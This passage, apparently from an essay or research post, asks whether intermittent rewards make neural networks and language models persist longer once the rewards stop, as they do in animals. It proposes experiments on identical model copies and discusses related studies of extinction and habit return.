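| Recent outcomes in the prompt, equally sure | The one with intermittent rewards | Failure looks like training |
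| As above, but with the outcomes hidden once rewards stop | Neither, or only slightly | The model can't see that it is failing |

The prediction for equally sure copies is the least certain. Schulz's copies with control started behind their twins on two of the four target sequences but still learned them faster, so a model's current answers don't fully determine how quickly it will change.

Schulz's procedure supplies most of the controls. The experimenter would start with identical copies of a model, train them on different schedules, then clear the prompt and reset the training program's running averages, so that only the weights carry over. But no design can match both the number of attempts and the number of rewards. If one copy is rewarded on each of 100 attempts and the other on half of its attempts, the second either gets fewer rewards or needs 200 attempts, so both versions are worth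 running. A language model's training data may also include text about people who keep trying, so a small network trained from scratch would make a useful comparison.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reports the closest experiment, but it doesn't settle the question. A simulated agent learned to press a lever that gave a reward half the time, and then the rewards stopped. The first stage ranged from 100 to 2,000 trials across runs, with the same reward schedule throughout.

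Restoring the rewards afterwards would also be worthwhile. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) explains that animals suppress an unrewarded habit rather than forget it, so it returns quickly when the reward does. The paper describes this as hard to reconcile with how networks learn. If a network's old habit also came back much faster than it was first learned, the difference between animals and networks would be smaller than it looks.

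The general claim that networks persist longer after intermittent rewards is weak by the marks in the table. The simplest shared formula predicts the opposite, and the explanations need assumptions that many networks don't meet. The narrower claim about a network that can see its recent failures is much stronger, because it requires only memory of those failures and a training history in which failures often came before a reward.

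Even an analogy that clearly succeeds might not be useful. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) found that intermittent rewards made people more likely to stick with the rewarded option after the rewards stopped, but this gain was much smaller than the loss during learning. A developer who wanted a more persistent model would have to measure both effects.
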